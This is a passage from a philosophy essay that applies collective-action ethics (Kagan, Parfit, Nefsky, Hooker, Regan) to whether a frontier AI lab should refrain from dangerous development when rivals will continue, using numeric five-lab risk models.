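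Richard's surplus is a buffer, which absorbs small changes in demand before they reach production. Budolfson also finds buffers in real supply chains. Shops can sell old meat to make dog food, and ranchers who face bad market conditions may feed their cattle less instead of breeding fewer. The chance of triggering an effect therefore depends less on how many people are involved than on how far the situation is from the tipping point. In the five-lab example, if each rival goes on with probability 0.9, the lab should expect three or four of them to go on. Its choice is decisive in the threshold version if exactly two go on, which has a chance of about 1 in 20, and in the replacement version if none do, which has a chance of 1 in 10,000. The second chance is smaller because zero is further from the number the lab expects.

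Hedden accepts that Kagan's conclusion depends on the evidence, but he thinks Budolfson exaggerates how much evidence people have. Buffers spread thresholds further apart rather than removing them, and crossing one then usually has a larger effect. A low price that changes nothing this year may also persuade a rancher to leave the business later. Above all, Budolfson gives his readers Richard's sales figures and tipping point, whereas not even industry experts know where the thresholds are for the world's chickens. A shopper who learned more would usually find that her purchase mattered less, but occasionally that it was right at the threshold.

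Hedden also points out that an act's expected effect doesn't have to equal the average effect for the act to be wrong. If a chicken's suffering outweighs the extra pleasure of a hundred chicken dinners, it is wrong to buy one dinner even if the purchase causes, in expectation, only a hundredth of a chicken's suffering. The same point applies to labs. In the threshold version with p at 0.9, the expected difference is only a quarter of the average, but that is still about 78 million deaths.

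But the appeal to ignorance suits shoppers better than labs, because a lab has only a handful of rivals, follows their announcements and sometimes hires their staff. Hedden treats elections differently from buying chickens because voters can learn from polls roughly how close they are to the threshold. Labs have something like polls too. When Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally, he gave every other lab a reason to raise its estimate of p.

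Kagan allows for such evidence. He imagines a phone call from the New Haven Friends of Chicken Consumption, who prove to him that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken that day. His purchase would be the 67th and couldn't trigger an order. He accepts that a consequentialist then can't object to his buying the chicken, unless doing so encourages others to eat more chicken. In the threshold and replacement versions, a lab that knew for certain that all four rivals would go on would be in the same position. Kagan's argument therefore gives no reason for restraint to someone who knows that it would change nothing.

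A separate question is how much a lab can know about its rivals. Aylsworth and Pham (2020), in *Consequentialism, Collective Action, and Causal Impotence*, describe Jack and Jill, who each choose between killing an animal for a tasty meal and eating a slightly duller vegan one. The animal dies if either of them kills it, so this is the replacement version with two agents. If Jill assumes that Jack will kill it, she does best to kill it too, since the animal will die anyway and she will get the better meal. If she assumes that he will refrain, she should refrain too. What she should do depends on her assumption about Jack, but Aylsworth and Pham deny that she is entitled to make one, because his choice is not settled until he makes it. They think it is more plausible to treat everyone else's behaviour as fixed in a crowd of millions. Frontier labs look much more like Jack and Jill than like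 such a crowd, since an executive who says that rivals will go on is predicting a few decisions by a few people, who may be making the same prediction about her.

One lab is also more likely to be decisive when there are few labs. Suppose there were 100 labs instead of five, and the 20% risk appeared once 60 went on. If each of the others went on with probability 0.9, the chance that one lab was decisive would be about one in 60 trillion. With five labs and a threshold of three, it is nearly 5%. In the threshold version, Budolfson's objection is therefore much weaker for labs than for shoppers. It keeps most of its force in the replacement version, because restraint helps only if every rival also holds back, and even four rivals are unlikely to all do that independently.

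Aylsworth and Pham conclude that expected value can't support a general rule for such cases, since too much depends on accidental details. By their estimate, one steer yields 4,560 small burgers, while a chicken feeds two or three people. Buying a burger is therefore far less likely than buying a chicken sandwich to cause an animal's death, and the argument against it is far weaker. The verdict on a lab also depends on accidental details, such as how many rivals it has and whether the same scare would stop them all.

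Budolfson describes a stranger consequence of judging acts by the difference they make. If factory farmers in a society of utilitarians produced so many surplus animals that no single purchase could ever have an effect, their added cruelty would remove the utilitarian objection to buying their meat. A lab could do something similar by announcing that it will build whatever its rivals leave unbuilt. If its rivals believe this, restraint becomes pointless for each of them, and they have a better excuse for continuing the more determined the lab is to go on.

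### Helping without deciding

Nefsky thinks that Kagan and his critics both wrongly assume that an act can help only if it might be decisive. Voters often see a vote as real progress towards electing their candidate without expecting it to settle the election. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues that they are right about something important. On her account, an act can help to bring about an outcome if, at the time, the outcome might still not happen partly because too few people act in that way. If a candidate has an even chance of winning, a vote for her has about an even chance of helping her to win, although it has almost no chance of deciding the result.

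This doesn't mean that taking part is always worthwhile. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, describes three walkers who meet two starving hikers beside a vending machine. Granola bars cost four dollars each, and the machine gives no change. One walker has a five-dollar bill, another has a ten, and the third has a quarter. The two bills buy three bars, and adding the quarter would buy nothing more, so the third walker has no good reason to put it in. Nefsky also denies that you have a reason to contribute to a joint effort when you are sure that nobody else will. Otherwise you would have a reason not to walk down a quiet street just because there would be a stampede if the whole city did.

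Nefsky's account can give labs more reason for restraint than Kagan's in the threshold version, but not in the replacement version, which best matches "someone else will build it". In the threshold version with p at 0.5, a lab that holds back has about a 69% chance of being among enough labs to prevent the risk, but only a 37.5% chance of being decisive. In the replacement version, the risk disappears only if all five labs hold back, and then each of them is decisive, so a lab's chance of helping is the same as its chance of making the difference.

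In *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024) object that helping matters only to the extent that it might make a difference. They imagine a worker who can help to unionise either the day shift or the night shift. The day shift needs three organisers. Three other people will come forward if a childcare bill passes, and nobody will if it fails, so her help would make no difference either way. The night shift needs four organisers, and she has an even chance of persuading three colleagues to join her. If she takes part, each campaign has a 50% chance of succeeding with her as one of four organisers. On their reading, Nefsky's account therefore gives her equally strong reasons to join either campaign. But she should obviously choose the night shift, where her effort might change the result.

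This case is more useful to labs than another argument about whether a tiny chance counts, because a lab has options besides stopping or going on. It can lobby for a treaty, pay for research on verifying a pause or try to arrange a joint halt with one rival. An engineer who might resign could organise her colleagues instead. If rivals are almost certain to ignore a lone exit, an act consequentialist should compare that exit with these alternatives, and may find that leaving alone resembles joining the day shift.

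Nefsky also worries that expected-value reasoning will be either too lenient or too strict. Nefsky's *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* compares Ms. Lavish, who drives her SUV for fun on most Sundays, with Ms. Green, who lives frugally and occasionally drives to the woods for a hike. If a single trip by each woman produces the same emissions, the two trips have the same expected harm. So if the chance of causing a disaster makes Ms. Lavish's drive wrong, Ms. Green's is probably wrong too, which seems harsh. Nye and colleagues reply that someone can have most reason not to do something without deserving blame for doing it. The problem is more relevant to someone who pays for a chatbot than to a frontier lab, whose contribution is substantial and ongoing.

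They also defend Kagan's approach against the charge that it is too weak. They say that in practice nobody can be certain the outcome is already settled, and that when it very probably is, people do have much weaker reasons to contribute. That seems right for the labs. On Kagan's argument, a lab still has some reason to hold back when its rivals are 90% or 99% likely to go on. But in the replacement version with independent rivals, raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the expected difference by a factor of ten thousand, from 160,000 deaths to 16.

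### When the expected difference favours going on

In the backfire version, the careful lab can make a difference in two opposite ways. If all four rivals hold back, its own restraint lowers the risk by 20 points. If all four go on, its restraint raises the risk by 2 points. With independent rivals, the expected benefit of holding back is therefore:

20 × (1 − p)⁴ − 2 × p⁴

At p = 0.5 this comes to 1.13 points in favour of restraint. At p = 0.9 it comes to 1.31 points against, or about 105 million more expected deaths. The two effects balance when p is about 0.64. Anyone who uses Kagan's reasoning to argue that a lab must not ignore a small chance of preventing a catastrophe must also accept that the lab can't ignore a large chance of making things slightly worse.

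The answer changes again if the rivals move together. With a 10% chance that all four hold back and a 90% chance that all four go on, restraint lowers the risk from 20% to 19.8%. A careful lab that could watch its rivals first, and held back only when they did, would lower the risk to 18%. In this version, expected-value reasoning favours conditional restraint over both stopping regardless and going on regardless.

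A lab may doubt that it is the careful one, but even a little confidence that it is can affect the decision. Suppose p is 0.9, the rivals are independent, and the lab gives the backfire version a 1% chance and the replacement version a 99% chance. Holding back then has an expected benefit of 0.002 points and an expected harm of about 0.013 points. Going on has the better expected outcome because of a possibility that the lab thinks very unlikely. An equally slight suspicion that the lab's presence makes everyone else hurry could reverse the result. Once rivals are nearly certain to go on, the chance of being the trigger is so small that almost any other effect of stopping outweighs it.

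## Judging acts together: Parfit on moral mathematics

Kagan's argument gives no reason for restraint to a lab that knows its rivals will go on, because such a lab has no chance of changing the outcome. Parfit (1984) offered a different kind of reason in *Reasons and Persons*, arguing that an act can be wrong because of what several people do together, even if it makes no difference by itself. The argument comes from a chapter about five mistakes people make when working out how much good or harm they do. Four years later he decided that this part of the chapter was mistaken.

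### Miners, voters and torturers

The first mistake is to divide the result of a joint action by the number of people who took part. Rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that will save them. You could join four others on the platform, who can raise the lift without you, or save ten people elsewhere by yourself. On what Parfit calls the share-of-the-total view, you should join them, because each of the five would then save 20 lives, which is more than ten. But the ten people elsewhere would die, and the miners would have been saved without you. The view also fails when you are one of only four people who can raise the lift. Your share of the hundred is then 25 lives, so you should apparently leave if you can save 50 elsewhere, although 50 more people would die overall. Parfit thinks you should choose the act that leads to the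 most lives being saved.

The miners example also applies to an engineer who says that someone else would fill her job. If a replacement would do the work equally well, her staying adds nothing, and she would have reason enough to leave if she could do even a modest amount of good elsewhere.

The third mistake is ignoring small chances. Suppose one vote has a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of deciding a US presidential election, and electing the better candidate would benefit two hundred million Americans. An altruist should vote if the average benefit to each of them is more than half the burden of voting. It may be reasonable to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but a nuclear engineer can't ignore the same chance of killing a million.

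The fourth and fifth mistakes are to ignore effects on many people because each effect is very small, or too small to notice. Parfit imagines that in the bad old days, a thousand torturers each caused his own victim severe pain by turning that victim's switch a thousand times. Now each torturer presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought each of these Harmless Torturers acts just as wrongly as he did in the bad old days.

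Parfit gave two possible explanations of why the torturers act wrongly: pain can become worse without the victim noticing, and the torturers together inflict great suffering. He believed that unnoticeable harms exist, but he thought it safer to rely on what the torturers do together. His reason was a case in which only one torturer turns up one morning, when the victims happen to be in natural pain equal to about five hundred turns of the switch. The torturer presses his button as usual. Many people think he does nothing wrong, and if they are right, the effects of one press can't be what makes the thousand torturers' acts wrong.

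### Two killers and one victim

The second mistake is to assume that if an act is right or wrong because of its effects, only the effects of that act count. Suppose X and Y shoot someone at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. He would still have died if only one of them had fired. Anyone who considers the shots one at a time has to conclude that neither man acted wrongly, which Parfit called absurd. He argued instead that an act that harms no one may still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. He thought any plausible moral theory, consequentialist or not, should accept this.

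The principle needs a way to tell who belongs to the group that together does harm. The victim would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire had nothing to do with the death. So Parfit defined the group as the smallest one whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted otherwise, which here includes only X and Y.

The definition can apply to the five labs if we treat the 20% risk of catastrophe as the harm. In the replacement version, the risk disappears only if all five hold back. So if all five go on, the smallest group whose restraint would have removed the risk is all five, and each lab may be acting wrongly. Each chief executive can truthfully say that her lab's restraint would have changed nothing, but X and Y can truthfully say the same about their own acts. If Parfit is right, the first premise of the inefficacy objection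 is false, because a lab can have a catastrophe-related reason to hold back even when doing so would leave the risk unchanged.

The threshold version is harder. The risk disappears if any three of the five labs hold back, so there are ten smallest groups that could remove it, and each lab belongs to six of them. Parfit noticed this problem of having more than one smallest group in another rescue case, where five people stand on a platform that needs only four. He was sure that the five together save the miners, but he admitted that his definition needed a further claim.

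One repair is to count every lab that belongs to at least one smallest group as acting wrongly, which includes all five. This is better than saying that nobody acts wrongly unless there is a single smallest group. When exactly three labs go on, each makes the full 20-point difference and is plainly at fault, and it would be odd if they could all become innocent by getting two more labs to join them.

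Legal theorists use a similar test, which someone's act passes if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the harm. Barry and Øverland, in *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions*, illustrate it with Robinson, who drowns when 51 people shovel garden waste into the lake around his island. If 40 loads are enough to flood the island, each of the 51 people belongs to some set of 40 in which every load was needed. But they think the test includes too many people. Suppose Bill and Ben each throw a rock at a window. Bill's rock shatters it, and Ben's passes the test even though it only flies through the hole.

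If a rival's system caused a catastrophe while a lab's own dangerous system was still unfinished, the lab would be in Ben's position. That may be a good reason to say afterwards that the lab didn't cause the catastrophe. It helps less when a lab is deciding whether to go on, because the lab doesn't yet know whether it will turn out to be Bill or Ben.

### Going on only because the others do

Two more of Parfit's cases begin with X tricking someone into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. In one, Y then kills the victim painlessly. This is better for the victim, but Parfit still thinks Y acts wrongly, because X and Y together kill the victim. In the other, Y saves another person's life by doing something that also kills the victim at once, and he does it because he knows the victim is about to die anyway. Parfit thinks Y is right to do this. Y would not have acted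 if X hadn't used the poison, so X on his own is the smallest group.

Chappell (2021) explains in *Parfit's Ethics* that an overdetermined act therefore counts as wrong only if the agent would have done it anyway. This matters for labs, since many of the people who run them say they go on only because others will. In the backfire version, if the careful lab would have gone on whatever its rivals did, it belongs to the group of five and may be acting wrongly, even though its presence lowers the risk from 22% to 20%. If it would have stopped had the other four stopped, those four are the smallest group and it isn't a member. So Parfit's principle can excuse a careful lab, but only if the lab would stop if the race ended. A lab can easily promise to do that, but it is hard to check whether it would.

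The labs can't all use this excuse at once. Suppose that in the replacement version each lab would stop if and only if all four others did. Any four labs would then form a smallest group, because the fifth would follow them. Each lab belongs to four of the five such groups. If instead every lab would stop as soon as one rival did, any of them could end the race alone, and the claim that restraint changes nothing would be false for all five.

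Frank Jackson objected that a consequentialist can't treat the two poison cases differently, because Y's act benefits someone in both, and it shouldn't matter whether that person is the victim or somebody else. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, replies that Jackson overlooks whether Y's act depends on X's. The cases do differ in this way, but it isn't obvious that a consequentialist should care. If the difference matters, two careful labs could lower the risk by the same amount and only one would be acting wrongly, because of how it would have behaved in a race that never took place.

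### A lab that is certain of its rivals

Parfit also stated a principle about when people should join in doing good, which he labelled C10. He illustrated it with a thousand wounded men lying thirsty in the desert and a thousand altruists, each of whom can pour a pint of water into a cart. The men will share the water equally, so each pint gives each man only a thousandth of a pint more. According to C10, each member of a group ought to act in a certain way if:

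1. the group would benefit people if enough members acted in this way,
2. it would benefit them most if all the members did, and
3. each member knows this and believes that enough of them will take part.

In the replacement version, "enough" labs means all five. C10 gives the labs a duty to hold back only if every one of them believes that enough will hold back. A lab that is certain a rival will go on doesn't believe this, so one such lab stops C10 from applying to any of the five.

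Even for a lab that expects its rivals to hold back, C10 adds little to act consequentialism. If the lab believes that all four rivals will hold back in the replacement version, its own restraint makes a 20-point difference to the risk, so act consequentialism already gives it a reason to hold back. The same is true in the threshold version if exactly two rivals will hold back. If three or four will, the risk is already gone, and Parfit adds that nobody has a moral reason to join a group that is large enough without them, just as nobody has a reason to add a pint to a full cart. For labs that know what their rivals will do, C10 requires restraint only when it would change the risk.

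But C10 gives one set of conditions for having a duty, and there may be others. Parfit's parallel principle about harm, C12, covers people who would cause suffering if enough of them acted in a certain way, and the most suffering if they all did. If each of them knows this and believes that enough will take part, each acts wrongly by joining in. Under C12, a lab that is sure the other four will go on is also sure that enough will, so it seems to have a duty to hold back after all.

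The difficulty is C12's requirement that suffering be greatest if everyone takes part, because in the threshold and replacement versions five labs create no more risk than four. Parfit considered the same objection to his verdict on the torturers and replied that the principle needed a complicated qualification, which he didn't give. If a tie for the greatest harm meets the requirement, C12 implies that all five labs act wrongly in both versions. Otherwise, it doesn't apply to labs that are sure restraint would change nothing. Allowing ties wouldn't make C12 apply to the backfire version, where the risk is highest when only the careful lab holds back.

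If nobody has a reason to join a group of rescuers that is already large enough, perhaps nobody has a reason to stay out of a group of killers that is already large enough either. X and Y, each certain that the other will shoot, could then both shoot without acting wrongly. Parfit clearly didn't want that result. But to avoid it, we have to explain why unnecessary killing is worse than unnecessary rescuing is good, and we can't appeal to the difference each act makes, because neither makes any.

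### Parfit changes his mind

Parfit (1988) withdrew the appeal to sets of acts in *What We Together Do*, a draft from March of that year. He now thought that we never need this appeal, and that act consequentialism can deal with all his cases one act at a time. The draft is rough and unfinished, but its main argument is clear.

Parfit starts by distinguishing what would be right if you knew all the facts from what is right given your evidence. In one example, floodwater is rising around several miners, who are equally likely to be in shaft A or shaft B. Closing the first gate saves ten of them if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B. Closing the second does the reverse, and closing the third saves nine wherever they are. You should close the third gate, although you can be certain that one of the others would have saved ten. Parfit calls this act objectively wrong but subjectively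 right. Act consequentialists should use subjective rightness, which depends on an act's expected good, to decide both how to act and whom to blame.

He then describes choices as positions in a landscape, where higher ground means a better outcome. Someone who could improve the outcome by acting differently is on a slope. Someone who can't change it alone is in a flat valley, and someone who would make it worse by changing course alone is on a lower peak. The five-lab example contains all three positions. The table shows a lab's position when all five go on, and the group that does the harm on Parfit's earlier view.

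| Version | If this lab alone holds back | Smallest group (1984) | Position (1988) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | Risk falls by 4 points | Not needed, since each lab adds risk by itself | Slope |
| Threshold | No change | Any three labs | Flat valley |
| Replacement | No change | All five | Flat valley |
| Backfire, careful lab | Risk rises by 2 points | All five, or the other four if it goes on only because of them | Lower peak |

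In a flat valley, trying for the better outcome can't do any harm, and it helps if enough others try too. So if there is the slightest chance that they will, an act consequentialist should try. Parfit concludes that there is no need to mention groups. But he points out that such valleys are seldom quite flat, because someone who acts alone often loses a little and achieves nothing, which turns the valley into a lower peak. A lab that stops gives up revenue and useful research, so it has to weigh these losses against its chance of being decisive. This is Kagan's calculation again, and in the replacement version that chance is tiny if the lab's rivals decide independently and are each likely to go on.

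Parfit also returned to the two killers. If neither knew about the other, each had every reason to believe that he was killing someone, so each acted wrongly in the subjective sense. If they planned it together, each made it more likely that the other would shoot, and acted wrongly in agreeing to the plan. Similarly, if an AI lab's early launches and announcements helped start the race, it may not be able to excuse them by saying that its rivals are now bound to go on.

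In the remaining case, two killers have made no agreement, and each is certain that the other will shoot. Parfit asks why they shot. They may have been following orders or trying to shield each other from sole responsibility, and they may deserve blame for their motives. But he no longer says that each acts wrongly because of what they do together.

For very small effects, Parfit argues that the appeal to groups still relies on single acts. We can't say who belongs to the group of torturers without knowing whose button presses really make the pain worse. We also have to know how much worse to say how strong each torturer's reason to stop is, since dividing up the total would repeat the first mistake. He also reconsiders the lone torturer, now an innocent nephew who is offered a turn on the machines. The machines are already half primed, either by other torturers or by a flash of lightning.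 He can't see why it should matter which, because the victims suffer the same either way.

### What the retraction leaves

The other four mistakes are still mistakes, and the 1988 argument depends on avoiding them. For instance, a lab that ignored small chances would see no reason to leave a flat valley. Parfit still allows that a group can act wrongly even if none of its members does. Five labs that all go on may each be doing the best they can, given what the others do, while together doing much worse than they could. But he adds that only individuals make decisions or deserve blame, so the group's wrongdoing doesn't give any one lab a duty to stop.

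Another idea from the book remains more useful. Parfit said that someone who has done the best they can alone should also ask whether they belong to a group that could do better, and whether they could persuade it to. Persuasion is an act with effects, so an act consequentialist can accept this without judging acts in sets. Trying to persuade the others may be the main duty left to a lab whose lone exit would change nothing. In the draft, Parfit also suggests that it may help us to take small contributions seriously if we remind ourselves that we belong to a group that does great harm.

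Parfit gives up the claim that would have helped most against the inefficacy objection. In 1984 he thought it absurd to say that neither killer acts wrongly, but in 1988 he accepted that, in the objective sense, neither does. He makes this easier to accept by showing that nearly all real killers would be guilty on other grounds. When each killer is certain what the other will do, Parfit faults only their motives. Someone who still thinks that each does wrong can reasonably count this against act consequentialism and look for another explanation of why.

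### Intentions, tendencies and weights

Tadros (2021), in *Overdetermination and Obligation*, rejects Parfit's earlier view that an act's wrongness depends directly on the consequences of the group of acts it belongs to. He suggests that when an act makes no difference to a harm but belongs to a group of acts that does, whether it is wrong depends on the agent's intentions. Those intentions also affect whether the agent is liable to be punished, to pay compensation or to be harmed in self-defence. This goes further than Parfit's draft, in which bad motives made the killers blameworthy but didn't make their acts wrong.

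This explanation fits X and Y better than it fits AI labs, because the two killers presumably want their victim dead, while no frontier lab wants a catastrophe. An executive may want to stay ahead partly to make AI safer and partly to make money, and she accepts the risk of catastrophe for the sake of both. To condemn her on Tadros's grounds, a critic would have to show that accepting such a risk for profit is itself a bad enough intention.

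Petersson thinks Parfit never showed that the two shots, taken as a set, harm the victim. The smallest change that would have prevented this set is for one man not to fire, and the victim would still have died. But each shot begins a process that would kill the victim unless something else killed him first. Petersson calls this a causal tendency and says an act consequentialist could count it as a reason against an act, though he doesn't claim they must. He concludes that people who share Parfit's intuition about the killers need not believe that merely taking part in something is wrong.

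His best example is the collapse of the Newfoundland cod stock. Perhaps the cod would have disappeared just as fast if any one crew hadn't fished. The crews form a group only because their fishing tended to destroy the stock, and they needn't have belonged to the same union or agreed on anything. On this view, whether an alignment researcher at a dangerous lab shares in the wrong depends on what her own work tends to bring about, not on who pays her salary.

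Causal tendencies fit the replacement version well, because each lab that goes on would create the full risk by itself. They fit the threshold version less well, because one lab needs two others to create the risk. A tendency can also be outweighed. If X's shot kills the victim but also saves someone else, Petersson thinks X does the right thing if he had no better option, although the tendency to kill still counts against the act. A careful lab in the backfire version could defend itself the same way.

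Barry and Øverland suggest that the weight of such a reason depends on how bad the outcome is and how likely the agent is to be among those who cause it. With 51 people shovelling and 40 loads needed, each person has a 40 in 51 chance, or about 78%, of being among them. For five equal labs that all go on, the chance would be three in five in the threshold version and one in five in the replacement version.

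Even so, they think it is far worse to impose a 1 in 51 risk of death on someone than to have a 1 in 51 chance of being the one who kills a person who will die anyway. Only the first could make a difference to whether anyone dies. So one of the shovellers, Tom, may throw his waste into the lake if that is the only way to save somebody else from drowning, but not just to help a neighbour tidy her garden. If he does it to dig up precious stones, he shouldn't keep all the proceeds. By the same reasoning, a lab that is certain its rivals will go on might appeal to lives that its medicines would save, but it would have a much weaker case if it could point only to its revenue.

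## Rule consequentialism: judging the rule, not the single choice

In his 1988 draft, Parfit considered two killers, each certain that the other would shoot, and could fault them only for their motives. A rule consequentialist can say that both acted wrongly, because any good moral code forbids killing innocent people, even those who would have died anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) traces the theory to George Berkeley, who wrote in 1712 that we should frame rules for the good of mankind and then let those rules guide what we do.

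### Hooker's definition, clause by clause

The best-known modern version comes from Brad Hooker's book *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000). By his definition, which Driver (2002) quotes in full in a review of the book, an act is wrong if and only if the best code of rules forbids it. The best code is the one that would have the greatest expected value if the overwhelming majority of people everywhere, in each new generation, internalised it. Hooker measures value by well-being, with some priority for the worst off, and subtracts the burdens of getting people to internalise the code. If several codes tie, he picks the one closest to conventional morality.

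People internalise a rule when it shapes their motives and habits. Hooker can therefore count effects that don't come from people obeying the rule, such as the reassurance of knowing that your neighbours disapprove of theft. Tobia writes in *Rule-Consequentialism's Assumptions* that Hooker takes the overwhelming majority to be 90%.

The clause about new generations means Hooker imagines teaching the code to children who haven't yet learned another one. Otherwise, the difficulty of changing sexists' minds would count against a code that treats women as equals. By the same reasoning, the difficulty of talking today's AI executives out of racing doesn't count against a rule that forbids racing.

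The difficulty of teaching a code can still change which code is best. Suppose a simple code would produce n units of good once people accepted it, and a more demanding code would produce n + 5. If teaching the simple code uses up 1 unit of good and teaching the demanding one uses up 7, their totals are n − 1 and n − 2, so the simple code is better. If two codes tie, the one closer to conventional morality wins, because social change tends to have unexpected effects, and these are usually bad.

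Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, thinks the best code would look familiar. It would forbid assault, theft, lying and breaking promises, and it would require people to look after their children and friends and to do some good for strangers. A rule against taking steps that might kill everyone would be easy to add. It is short, most people will never be tempted to break it, and the benefit could be enormous if nearly everyone accepted it.

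### Why "it changes nothing" is no defence

Suppose your boss asks whether you left work early yesterday. You did, but nobody saw you, and the truth will only annoy her. A lie would do slightly more good. On Hooker's theory you should still tell the truth, because the best code forbids lying and no disaster is at stake.

A lab that says its restraint would change nothing is likewise talking about the effects of a single act. A rule consequentialist considers effects when choosing the code, by asking what would happen if nearly everyone accepted a given rule. If the best code forbids the dangerous step, the lab acts wrongly by taking it, even if restraint would leave the risk unchanged. Rule consequentialism therefore rejects the first premise of the inefficacy objection. The lab has a catastrophe-related reason to hold back, because the danger of catastrophe is why the code contains the rule.

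Hooker's case for relying on rules starts from the observation that people who calculate the consequences of each act tend to underestimate the harm to others when they stand to gain. They also know that everyone else does this. If people kept promises only when their own calculations favoured it, nobody could rely on a promise. The labs are in much the same position, since each may trust its own estimate of how careful it is and doubt everyone else's.

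An act consequentialist can agree with most of this. Hooker says nearly all consequentialists recommend rules for everyday decisions, and Driver points out that an act consequentialist can treat them as rules of thumb. Act and rule consequentialism disagree about a lab that breaks a good rule after working out, correctly, that keeping it would achieve nothing. An act consequentialist may think the way the lab decided was foolishly risky, but can't say the lab acted wrongly.

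Rule consequentialism also differs from asking "What if everyone did that?" If everyone became an AI safety researcher, nobody would grow food, but it isn't wrong to become one. A rule that lets people choose their own careers works well, because they don't all choose the same career. Hooker also counts the burden of teaching a rule and how people feel about living under it, which the question leaves out.

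### When one lab rejects the rule

Suppose the rule is "do not take the step", and any lab that accepts it also follows it. Without the rule, all five labs take the step and the risk is 20%. The table shows the risk at different levels of acceptance.

| Version | All five accept | One rejects | Two reject | Four reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | 0% | 4% | 8% | 16% |
| Threshold | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
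| Replacement | 0% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Backfire | 0% | 20% | 20% | 22% if only the most careful lab accepts, otherwise 20% |

If all five labs accept the rule, it removes the whole risk in every version, so expected deaths fall by 1.6 billion. In the threshold version, the rule still works if one or two labs reject it, because it takes three to create the risk. In the graded version, one lab's refusal leaves 4 of the 20 points of risk in place.

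In the replacement version, a single refusal brings back the full 20%. The rule is then worse than no rule, since four labs have given up useful work and nobody is safer. So the rule's advantage can disappear where the inefficacy objection is strongest. A rule consequentialist can reply that the fifth lab is the one acting wrongly, which may be true but doesn't help the other four decide what to do.

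### The ideal-world objection

According to the ideal-world objection, rule consequentialists choose rules for a world in which nearly everyone accepts them, then apply those rules in a world where few people may accept them. A rule that works well when widely accepted can be useless or harmful when it isn't. Hooker discusses an early version of the objection, made by David Lyons in 1965. Suppose the best code contains a burdensome rule to protect the environment, and you notice that nobody else is following it. If you follow it anyway, you take on the burden and the environment is no better off. Lyons thought it unfair to require this.

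The rule "do not take the step" is useless in the replacement version if only one lab follows it, and harmful in the backfire version if only the careful lab follows it.

One reply is to choose rules without assuming that everyone will accept them. Hooker assumes 90% acceptance, while Michael Ridge proposes considering every level of acceptance. Hooker and Fletcher continue the debate in *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*. But even if 90% of humanity accepted the rule, the people who run the frontier labs could all belong to the other 10%.

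Hooker's code also includes a rule to prevent disasters, which overrides the other rules. This rule might allow or even require the careful lab to go on in the backfire version. Any lab that believes it is the careful one will be tempted to appeal to this rule.

Critics also call it incoherent to choose rules for their good consequences and then keep them when breaking them would do more good. Hooker answers that this would be incoherent only if the theory began with a commitment to doing as much good as possible, and his doesn't. He defends his theory by arguing that it fits our moral convictions better than its rivals do and gives them a single impartial explanation. He calls this kind of fit reflective equilibrium.

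This answers the charge of incoherence, but it makes the theory depend heavily on people's beliefs about particular cases, and here those beliefs conflict. Many people think nobody should help build something that might kill everyone, whatever others do. Many also think nobody has to make a large sacrifice that helps no one. In the replacement version, a strict rule against the step fits the first belief but conflicts with the second.

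### Regan's cooperators

In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), Donald Regan starts from two intuitions that he finds equally compelling. The first is that each person should do whatever has the best consequences in their circumstances. The second is that any group of people should do whatever has the best consequences its members can bring about together. Regan looks for a theory that is "adaptable", meaning that the people who follow it, however many there are, are sure to produce the best results they can as a group, given what everyone else does.

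Rule consequentialism isn't adaptable, since it can go badly when only a few people follow it. Regan shows that act consequentialism isn't adaptable either. The blog post *Co-operative Utilitarianism* (2010) sets out his example of two people, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button. If both push, they produce 10 units of good. If neither pushes, they produce 6, and if only one pushes, they produce nothing. When neither pushes, each has done the best he could given what the other did, so both have satisfied act consequentialism. But together they have produced 6 when they could have produced 10.

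Regan argues that no theory can be adaptable if it only describes which act to perform. His own theory, cooperative utilitarianism, therefore also prescribes a way of deciding, which has two steps:

1. Find out who else is willing and able to cooperate in producing the best consequences.
2. Do your part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside it will behave.

Regan found a similar idea in a neglected passage by the economist Roy Harrod. Harrod suggested that when a good practice isn't widely followed, conscientious people should ask whether it would still do enough good if they alone followed it.

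Suppose two careful labs face three defectors, who will go on whatever anyone else does. Each careful lab first establishes that the other is willing to cooperate. In the graded version, their best plan is for both to hold back, which lowers the risk from 20% to 12%. In the threshold and replacement versions, the three defectors alone create the full 20%, so the careful labs cannot lower it by stopping. Under Regan's theory, they then have no reason to stop to reduce the risk, and should do whatever else would do the most good, such as sharing their safety research or trying to win over one of the defectors.

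The backfire version needs a small change to include two careful labs. Suppose the risk is 20% as long as at least one of them stays in the race, and 22% if both leave. Then at least one should stay, but the other could stop building and work on safety if that would do more good. They couldn't divide the work this way if both had to follow the rule "do not take the step".

In the cases so far, well-informed act consequentialists could reach the same results. Regan's theory does better in the threshold version with only two defectors and three careful labs. If the three careful labs all hold back, the risk falls to zero. But if all three are going on, none can lower the risk by stopping alone, so each can satisfy act consequentialism by going on, and the risk stays at 20%. Under Regan's theory, three labs that recognise one another as cooperators must all hold back.

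In the replacement version, a single defector removes this advantage. If the fifth lab won't join, the four cooperators can't reduce the risk unless they can persuade it to.

A commenter on the blog post objects that Whiff and Poof could talk to each other, and that an act consequentialist should then propose that they both push, which would solve the problem. The post's author replies that they might agree to push and then both perversely fail to, and each would still have satisfied act consequentialism. This is a good point about the theory, but two labs that had reached an agreement and trusted each other would probably keep it.

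The harder problem for labs is finding out who will cooperate. A lab that intends to go on can gain by pretending to be willing to stop, and even two honest labs may each wait for the other to commit first. The philosopher Jonathan Harrison saw a related problem in Harrod's idea, which he dismissed as circular or self-contradictory because whether I am a cooperator seems to depend on whether you are, and vice versa. Regan argues that the idea is logically sound, but that doesn't make a rival's intentions easier to verify.

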